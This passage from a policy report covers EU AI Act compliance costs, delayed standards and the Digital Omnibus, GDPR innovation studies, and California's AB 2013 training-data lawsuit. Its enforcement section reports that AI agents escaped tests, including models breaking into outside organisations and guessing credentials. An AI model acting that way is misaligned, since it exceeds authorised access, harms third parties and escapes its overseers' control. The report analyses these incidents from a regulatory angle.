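Actual spending can't settle the argument yet, because no company has had to comply with the high-risk duties, which did not apply in any of the five years that the forecasts covered. A cost of €31 billion appeared in a headline again in March 2026, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. If that is the 2021 figure, it is a forecast of costs that nobody has yet had to pay.

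Neither forecast is much use for estimating frontier developers' costs. Both predate the rules on general-purpose models, and a method built around a €170,000 system would work poorly for a model that costs a thousand times as much to train.

### How late standards add to the cost

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but sets no numerical thresholds. Technical standards are supposed to fill that gap. If a company follows a "harmonised standard" that the EU has published in its official journal, regulators presume that the company complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

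In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they published one standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Without a standard, a company has to guess what the law requires or wait for one. Suppose a firm that sells software for screening job applicants spends €200,000 on testing and documentation now. If a later standard requires a different test and makes a third of this work useless, the firm has wasted about €67,000. If it waits, it may finish late and lose months of sales. Neither loss appears in the forecasts, which assume that companies have already adjusted to the rules.

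Outside certifiers also told Renda and colleagues in 2021 that they could hardly estimate a price without defined requirements and tests. Few had the expertise to certify software, and experts expected high testing costs in the first years because no common procedures existed. The study predicted that a rush of applicants to a few certifiers would raise prices.

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It points them instead to the Code of Practice, which gives practical guidance. Following the Code does not create the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

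### The Digital Omnibus

The late standards were one of the main reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the new deadlines the most significant change for most businesses. They give sellers of systems for the listed uses 16 more months to comply, and makers of regulated products another year.

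The omnibus also added the ban on sexual-image apps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus gives companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and gives the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, a larger enforcement role. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

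The Commission estimated that the wider package of digital reforms that included the omnibus would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity rules, so it is a poor guide to savings from the AI Act changes. Using the CEPS study's range of €347–726 million a year, a rough estimate is that a 16-month delay would save companies €460–970 million. Firms that had already prepared for August 2026 save much less because they have spent the money, so the late change favoured competitors that had put off the work.

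Civil-liberties groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package as a retreat from protections that the EU had already promised. Until December 2027, for example, a job applicant rejected by an AI system can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but not on the Act's requirements for documentation and human oversight. Some of this loss may continue after the delay ends, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless the maker significantly changes their design. A later start therefore exempts more systems.

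Other critics think the omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive requirements later.

The best defense of the postponement is a narrow one, that companies could not follow standards that did not exist. The delay will solve that problem only if the standards bodies finish the standards before the first new deadline, which is about a year away.

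### The first enforcement cases

The omnibus did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and fine them up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a developer with $30 billion in global turnover is $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

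The Commission has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google announced a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems by guessing credentials, which it treated as part of the exercise.

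OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies partly on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

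Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, the only known burden on the two companies is the work of answering those requests.

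### Does the Act cover testing?

The outcome of the cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without regulatory paperwork, on the assumption that an unreleased model stays in the laboratory. Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on this summer's two incidents because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still act by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

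The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers of the most powerful models must assess the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. But neither company set out to test its agents on real organisations, so it is debatable whether an escape counts as real-world testing. The duty to assess development risks may also apply only once a model is on the market. The Commission's position could therefore depend heavily on whether the agents ran on models that the companies were already selling in Europe.

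If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply while a developer knows least about what its model can do, even if the model harms outsiders. If the Commission is right, developers risk a large fine when a safety test goes wrong, and some might therefore run fewer tests of dangerous abilities. The Commission could make this less likely by penalising developers for weak containment, not for running the test. Its questions about whether models can break out of their environments suggest it may take this approach.

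The companies might also defend themselves on timing. OpenAI disclosed its breach before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the duties, though the duties had already applied for almost a year. A fined company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

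## GDPR: measured effects of a digital regulation on innovation

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on innovation. The best available substitute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Economists have had years to compare businesses before and after it. Like the AI Act, the GDPR covers companies in almost every industry, reaches foreign firms that serve Europeans, and allows large fines (up to 4 percent of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher).

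Under GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, to use personal data. It must keep the data secure, report breaches promptly, and correct or delete a person's data on request. These requirements could discourage new products because compliance costs money and because a company that can do less with personal data may earn less from it, especially from targeted advertising.

### What a fair comparison needs

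To estimate how many products companies would have launched without the GDPR, most researchers use a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in Europe and subtract the change in a place the law did not reach, usually the United States. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2018 can't isolate the law's effect, because much else changed.

Suppose European start-ups closed 100 investment deals a month before the law and 90 after it, while American start-ups went from 100 to 120. If European deals would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones, the law reduced them by 30 a month, or a quarter of the 120 expected without it. Only 10 of those 30 are an observed decline, and the other 20 depend on the assumption about growth.

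That assumption is more believable if the two regions had followed similar trends for years before the law. It fails if something else affected only one of them at the same time, such as the American corporate tax cut of 2018. It also fails if the law affects the comparison group. GDPR covers American firms with European customers, which makes the measured effect too small. If investors move money from Europe to America because of the law, the measured effect is too large, because each deal that moves counts as both a European loss and an American gain.

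### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Around a third of available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

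The apps that left had only 3.3 percent of total usage, so few people missed them. The new apps that never appeared may matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. It would hardly have changed if developers could predict success well, because GDPR would then have discouraged mainly failures. The share of total usage that went to each quarter's new apps fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps.

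In a model of how people choose apps, the estimated long-run loss to users is about 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps. The estimate falls to 17.5 percent if developers have a slight ability to predict which apps will succeed.

All of these estimates assume that GDPR caused the decline, but the study has no real comparison group to test that. In the year after GDPR, 42.1 percent of apps made by EU developers left the store, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent in each of six non-EU countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and her co-authors think GDPR affected developers worldwide, but another worldwide cause could have produced the same figures.

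Google may have done that. According to a University of Oxford critique (2022), Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps and that it was also removing copycats and apps that broke its privacy rules. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop. It shrank by about 10 percent in the quarters after GDPR, compared with 8 percent before.

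Janßen and her co-authors also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps. This is consistent with an effect of the GDPR, but Google's clean-up may also explain part of it because it targeted some of the same apps.

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain the fall. The fall began before GDPR took effect, but developers may have seen the law coming. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business. GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, perhaps by much less than 47 percent, while Google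 probably caused a large part of the mass exit.

### Investors and European start-ups

Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares deals by technology start-ups in the EU, the United States and other countries between January 2014 and April 2019. European start-ups closed 26.1 percent fewer deals per month than American ones after GDPR took effect, relative to the earlier difference between them, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The decline was 34 percent for early-stage deals and about 31 percent for start-ups that relied more on data.

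Several details suggest that GDPR was at least part of the cause. The decline was larger for firms that sell to consumers, which handle more personal data than firms that sell to businesses. It was much smaller between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018, when companies had to start obeying it. A comparison with countries other than the United States gave a similar result, so an American boom probably doesn't explain the decline.

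Foreign investors pulled back more than domestic ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, found that deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2 percent relative to the United States, compared with 12.1 percent for deals with investors from the start-up's own country. A likely reason is that an investor in Berlin knows more than one in Boston about how strictly German officials will enforce the law, so needs to spend less finding out. First-round deals, which help new companies get started, fell by 17.8 percent.

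Later work narrows the finding. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, which made up for part of the loss. Two of the researchers had funding from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group.

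A newer version of the same study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and those that don't. The estimate therefore excludes anything that affected all American start-ups equally, such as a tax cut. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent. This is probably the most convincing of the venture capital results, but it covers only one kind of deal and is weak evidence about total investment.

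Even if European deals really fell, some of the money may have gone to American start-ups instead, so the world may have lost fewer inventions than Europe did. Jia, Jin and Wagman compare this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each country can attract investment by keeping its rules lax, even if every country would be better off with the same strict rules.

### What GDPR costs a typical firm

Survey estimates of the cost of complying with GDPR range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million for the largest. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a large cloud provider's billing records for a sample of 37,304 firms in the EU and the United States. It excludes multinationals and compares firms that used only European data centres with similar firms that used only American ones.

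The European and American firms had followed similar trends before GDPR. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Some of that reduction is what the law was meant to achieve. A shop that deletes customer records it never uses loses nothing, and hackers who break in can steal less.

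In a model of how firms combine data and computing, GDPR had the same effect as a 22 percent increase in the price of data, and the increase was larger for smaller firms. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by about 0.6 percent for software firms, 0.16 percent for services and 0.08 percent for manufacturers. A software firm that spends €10 million a year on production would pay about €62,000 more, and a manufacturer of the same size about €8,000 more. Across all EU firms in these industries, the cost is €18.1 billion a year.

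These figures include only costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds. They leave out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, and the value of any products that firms gave up. The researchers also could not see what firms had used the data for.

Still, a 0.6 percent increase in costs seems too small to reduce start-up deals by a quarter. Fixed costs and lost advertising revenue may explain part of the gap, since both matter more for a young consumer company than for an established manufacturer. Uncertainty probably contributed too, because GDPR requires "appropriate" security without specifying the measures, so an investor in 2018 could not be sure which products were legal. The investment studies may also overstate the effect.

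### When Italy lost ChatGPT

GDPR also lets regulators stop companies from using personal data. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why Italy's ban on ChatGPT made a good natural experiment. The regulator acted to protect privacy, not in response to economic conditions, and gave no warning. Many Italians were already using ChatGPT, so economists could compare them with people in neighbouring countries who still had it.

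*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered.

The data are much less alarming than that figure suggests. It covers only one of the study's four measures of output, the chance that a programmer releases a finished version of some software on a given day, and only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual 2.4 percent a day. The study had about 960 such programmers in Italy, so roughly a dozen fewer of them released software on each of the two days. The other three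 measures showed no significant change for this group, and none of the four did for programmers without an organisation. One significant result in eight comparisons could easily be chance.

The study's evidence on how users got around the ban is more convincing. A virtual private network (VPN) can make an Italian user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent that week. By the third working day, the researchers could no longer detect any fall in software releases.

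Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers and reached a different conclusion. In the short term, less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. A possible reason, according to Monash University's description of the project, is that ChatGPT often produced faulty answers, which are hard to deal with without expert knowledge.

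The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the suspension's harm. Even the newer result may not apply to today's AI systems, which make fewer mistakes and can complete whole programming tasks. Losing access to all of them would probably harm programmers far more now, but losing one might not, because they could switch to another.

### Size thresholds and small improvements

GDPR applies to small firms too, and its burden on them is one reason lawmakers often exempt them from other rules. But an exemption can also discourage innovation, because a firm loses it by growing. The best evidence comes from French labour law. A French company with 50 employees has to set up a works council and share profits with its staff, among other duties that smaller companies don't have.

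*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) examines how rules that take effect at 50 employees affect patenting. Larger firms are generally more likely to innovate, but the paper finds a sharp drop in innovation among firms just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose, most firms innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The paper estimates that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent.

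Nearly all of the lost innovation consisted of small improvements, while radical innovation hardly fell. If a firm with 48 employees needed four more workers to make a slightly better product, the extra profit might not cover the cost of the new duties. The profit from an invention that turned the firm into a company of 500 people would cover it.

The app study suggests otherwise, since GDPR seems to have prevented hits almost as often as failures. The difference probably depends on how well the inventor can predict success. A firm that expects a breakthrough will pay to comply with a rule. A developer who can't predict whether an app will succeed compares the cost of complying with what an average app earns, and may give up on one that would have been a hit.

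### Can rules encourage innovation?

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better ways of working. The modest version of this Porter hypothesis is that a rule encourages the kind of innovation it rewards, and the ambitious version is that firms gain enough from that innovation to cover the cost of complying.

The modest version has good support. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They found that the market increased covered companies' patenting of low-carbon technology by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patents. The ambitious version is harder to believe as a general rule, because it requires firms to have missed profitable improvements until a law made them look.

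Some studies found gains from GDPR too. Aridor and co-authors, cited in a review by Demirer and colleagues, found that the average value of data for advertising rose. One explanation is that people who dislike tracking opted out, leaving advertisers with better information about everyone else. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid found that a telecoms company could target its offers more effectively after asking customers for consent as GDPR requires. Neither result shows that firms invented better privacy technology. Another study in the review found that GDPR had no short-term effect on how internet networks connect to each other.

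Apps also became less intrusive. The share of new apps that requested at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before GDPR to 44 percent afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

Some of the missing products were also harmful. The Oxford critique describes apps that copy a paid app's code, add advertising trackers and take customers from the original developer. A study that measures innovation by counting apps includes these clones in the loss, even though their disappearance helps users and the original developers.

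Janßen and colleagues estimated that fewer apps would cost each user about $29 a year in the long run, while less intrusive apps would be worth between $1 and $11. They had little confidence in the $29 figure. Their estimate of the gain counts only permissions, so it leaves out benefits such as fewer stolen records, and it may also miss what people value about privacy. In Pew surveys cited by INFORMS, 91 percent of respondents thought they had lost control over how others collect and use their personal information.

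### What carries over to frontier AI

Of the lessons from GDPR, the one about uncertainty probably applies best to AI regulation. GDPR seems to have discouraged foreign investors partly because they could not tell what it required. Companies face the same uncertainty under the AI Act while they wait for its technical standards. Clearer standards would therefore reduce the risk for investors without weakening the law's protections.

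The size of GDPR's effects is a much worse guide to the effects of AI laws, especially the American state laws. GDPR applies to restaurants and jewellers, and a quarter of the published fines that Demirer and his co-authors collected were under €2,000. The state laws place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which many businesses need. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to write and publish documents, which does not make chips or training data more expensive. A 26 percent fall in venture deals is therefore a poor forecast of SB 53's effects. It is somewhat more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will affect many small companies.

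The French evidence suggests that compute thresholds may distort decisions more than revenue thresholds do. A developer whose sales are growing quickly is unlikely to turn away customers to stay below $500 million. But a developer planning a training run slightly above 10^26 operations could make it a little smaller and avoid the rules while giving up almost nothing. A developer that expected a major advance from a much larger run would probably do the run and comply.

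Economists will also struggle to repeat these studies for frontier developers, because there are so few of these developers. Individual decisions average out across thousands of start-ups, but among ten laboratories, one founder's change of plan could look like the effect of a law. A lost or delayed model matters far more than a lost app, because thousands of other companies may build on a single model. The effects of regulation might be easier to measure among those companies, for example by comparing countries that get a new model immediately with countries that get it months later.

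The AI Act may provide a better natural experiment in December 2027, when its rules for listed high-risk uses take effect. Researchers could then compare exam-marking software, which the rules cover, with timetabling software, which they don't. The same schools buy both, so this comparison would avoid many of the problems of comparing Europe with America.

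## California's training-data law: can developers be made to disclose?

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data. It doesn't limit what data they can use, whereas the GDPR restricts what companies may do with personal data. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, is now before the Ninth Circuit, and the ruling could affect how much any state can make AI developers disclose.

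### What developers must publish

The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or substantially modifies one, even if the system is free. It covers systems released since January 2022. Developers must post a summary on their websites that covers twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the kinds of data and the number of data points
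- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by a computer)

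The law requires only a "high-level summary" of training data, and developers can give dataset sizes as general ranges. A company that trained on 15 billion documents could presumably report "10 to 100 billion". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which names broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. An illustrator won't learn from a summary like that whether a model trained on a particular drawing.

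The law exempts systems used only for security, operating aircraft or national defence. It sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for what compliance costs. In its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI says it would need substantial time to find and catalogue its data, especially for older models. But it had already posted a short summary as a precaution, so the cost depends on how much detail California requires. The law also has no exemption for small firms, and a start-up that modifies someone else's model may not know what the original developer trained it on.

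The legal risks of disclosure may cost large developers more than the paperwork. If a developer states that a dataset contains copyrighted work, that could give a copyright holder a reason to sue.

California justifies the law by saying that buyers otherwise know very little. Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found developers least open about inputs such as training data and computing power. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026) cites the index in a brief supporting California. The brief, which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. A hospital might want to know whether a model was trained on medical literature, and a company might worry about liability for copyright infringement.

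### Why the judge refused to suspend the law

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his free-speech reasoning at length.

Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. If they weren't, AB 2013 would face strict scrutiny, because it tells companies what to talk about and so regulates speech by its content. The summaries don't advertise anything, but Ninth Circuit precedent also treats a required statement as commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. He thought the summaries did that because they help people choose between AI models.

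xAI had argued that the law's real purpose was political. It cited a legislative analysis that mentioned biased training data, and said California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing what they learned from. Bernal answered that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself suggested such a plan.

He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He was inclined to think the summaries qualified for the lenient Zauderer test, since they seemed factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied Central Hudson, the intermediate test.

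This is probably the ruling's weakest step. As LASST points out, the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that Zauderer can apply even when a law has nothing to do with deception. District judges have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

Bernal applied the intermediate test and found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not enough to justify compelling speech. Evidence might also later show that the summaries have little value or that the law requires more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win, which a preliminary injunction requires.

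xAI has a good argument against this conclusion. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company says that curiosity was the only interest California had asserted, and that Bernal relied on speculation about what the state might prove someday. Under Central Hudson, the state has the burden of proof. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever has the burden at trial also has it when a court considers a preliminary injunction. California can reply that helping people compare products is more than curiosity. It would also have much less to prove if the Ninth Circuit applied Zauderer.

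xAI also called the law too vague, because a company can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal thought the list of topics made the requirement clear enough, and noted that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. He left one real ambiguity for later. The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could include many datasets that a company tried and rejected.

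### Why the trade-secret claim failed

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. The Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, so xAI argued that forced publication takes its property without compensation. It said its trade secrets include where its data comes from, how much it has and how it cleans the data. It gave the example of a developer that trains a legal AI on an unusual source of court documents. The developer would lose its advantage if competitors learned of the source, because they could use it too.

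That example describes what some developer might do. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal said xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to succeed. California similarly argues on appeal that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The company could fix this weakness later by describing its secrets to the court under seal.

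xAI's own summary also hurts its claim. The company says the summary reveals no trade secrets, so if it satisfies the law, the law has taken nothing. xAI fears that California will demand more, but until the state does, a court can only guess what the company would have to reveal.

Another question is whether xAI could have expected to keep this information secret. It says it began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. This argument is reasonable for its first model, Grok-1, but xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor signed the law, and chose to offer them in California.

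*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) helps xAI. In that case, a federal appeals court in Boston ruled against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand. At the hearing before Bernal, xAI compared training data to ingredients, and LASST uses the comparison against xAI, since food companies have to list their ingredients. But food companies can protect a recipe by writing "natural flavors" on the label. AB 2013 offers similar protection if the state accepts "public internet data" as an answer, and much less if it insists on the names of individual sources.

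AB 2013 also has no procedure for withholding trade secrets. Oregon's drug-pricing law, which survived a similar challenge, lets manufacturers claim trade secrets before the state publishes their reports, and SB 53 lets frontier developers redact trade secrets. xAI relies on this difference, which California could remove with a short amendment.

xAI says the summaries are useless to consumers but very valuable to competitors, while California says they are useful to consumers but too general to help competitors. Both positions are awkward to defend, but either is possible. An engineer can learn from details that mean nothing to most customers. On the other hand, a buyer may only need to know whether a model was trained on medical journals, while a competitor would need to know which ones and in what proportion. Requiring less detail would weaken the trade-secret claim, but it would also make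 it harder to show that the summaries help anyone.

### Facts and opinions in the earlier cases

The earlier cases on compelled disclosure point in different directions.

| Case | What the government required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *NIFLA v. Becerra* (Supreme Court, 2018) | Pregnancy centres opposed to abortion had to tell clients that the state offers free or low-cost abortions | California lost. The Court said abortion was far from an uncontroversial topic |
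| *CTIA v. Berkeley* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Phone shops had to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | The city won under Zauderer |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Social media companies had to report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content | California lost under strict scrutiny |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Online services had to report on the risk that children would see harmful content, and reduce it | California lost under strict scrutiny |

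In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may well be commercial speech. But it faulted California for making companies explain their policies using categories the state had chosen, which would reveal their opinions on divisive subjects. In *NetChoice*, the court objected to making businesses "opine on" the risk to children. The warning in the phone case mostly told customers about federal guidelines, and the judges did not think it forced shops to take sides in a political fight, even though scientists disagreed about the danger of radiation.

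A disclosure requirement is therefore fairly likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it makes a company state facts about its own product that a buyer might use. It is much more likely to be struck down if the company has to judge a disputed risk or describe one in the government's terms. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may also be more suspicious of statements that make a product look harmful than of statements that explain how it works, though no court has made this a formal rule.

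A law that requires only factual disclosures can still face strict scrutiny. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a law that made professional fundraisers disclose what share of donations reached the charity, because it did not treat an appeal for charity as ordinary commercial speech.

Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires fall on the safe side of this line. The size of a dataset and the date a company collected it are facts about the product, much like the figures on a company's own emissions that the Ninth Circuit in November let California collect. How the data furthers the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it are closer to opinion, and xAI focuses on these two topics in its appeal. LASST sees nothing controversial in either. That will usually be right, because developers remove duplicates and broken files. But a developer that filters out what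 it considers hate speech or misinformation might have to explain the kind of choice that *X Corp.* protected. California could avoid the problem by accepting an answer such as "to improve quality".

### The appeal

xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. LASST replies that this would also protect a drug maker that would rather not mention side effects. California and LASST ask for the lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains why that free-speech organisation at Columbia University takes California's side. It argues that accurate information about products helps people make informed decisions, and that the law does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

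The choice of test also matters for other disclosure laws. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns that xAI's narrow reading of Zauderer would call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question, along with common disclosure rules in fields such as finance. A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to other AI laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. One of California's supporters told the publication that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Even if the judges uphold AB 2013, doing so under the intermediate test would give other developers a better basis for suing over other disclosure laws, and each lawsuit could delay a law for months.

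The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report cited by Popular AI. The question is relevant to AB 2013 because the law requires a summary to include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. Judges often challenge the side they end up supporting, so one question is weak evidence of the outcome.

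The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI for now, but its view of which test applies would guide lower courts in later cases.

### What this means for safety frameworks

SB 53 and similar laws require more from frontier developers than facts about training data, and some parts look much safer from constitutional challenge than others.

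Requirements to disclose basic details, such as a model's release date and intended uses, are about as constitutionally safe as anything in AB 2013. Whether outside evaluators tested the model is also a fact. Requiring a developer to publish its framework is probably defensible where the framework describes procedures the company already follows, since the court in *X Corp.* suggested that states can require companies to publish existing policies. Developers also write their frameworks in their own words.

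The duty to summarise risk assessments is more open to challenge. A test result, such as a model correctly answering 40 percent of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, is a fact, but whether the model creates a "material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths is a prediction about a disputed danger that the state defined. A developer could argue that these summaries resemble the reports in *NetChoice*, or the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in November.

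A developer could also argue that a framework isn't commercial speech, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's plans for preventing a pandemic. Business customers and investors might care more, since a serious accident could cost them money or shut down a service they depend on. If courts agreed with the developer and applied strict scrutiny, California could cite an unusually strong interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would also have to explain why confidential reports to the state would not be enough.

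As in the climate case, a court could strike down the requirement to publish risk judgements and leave the rest of SB 53 in place.

### How to write a safer disclosure law

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to connect each disclosure to the product and its users, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For example, a safety law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran and the results, without requiring it to say whether the model is "catastrophically" dangerous.

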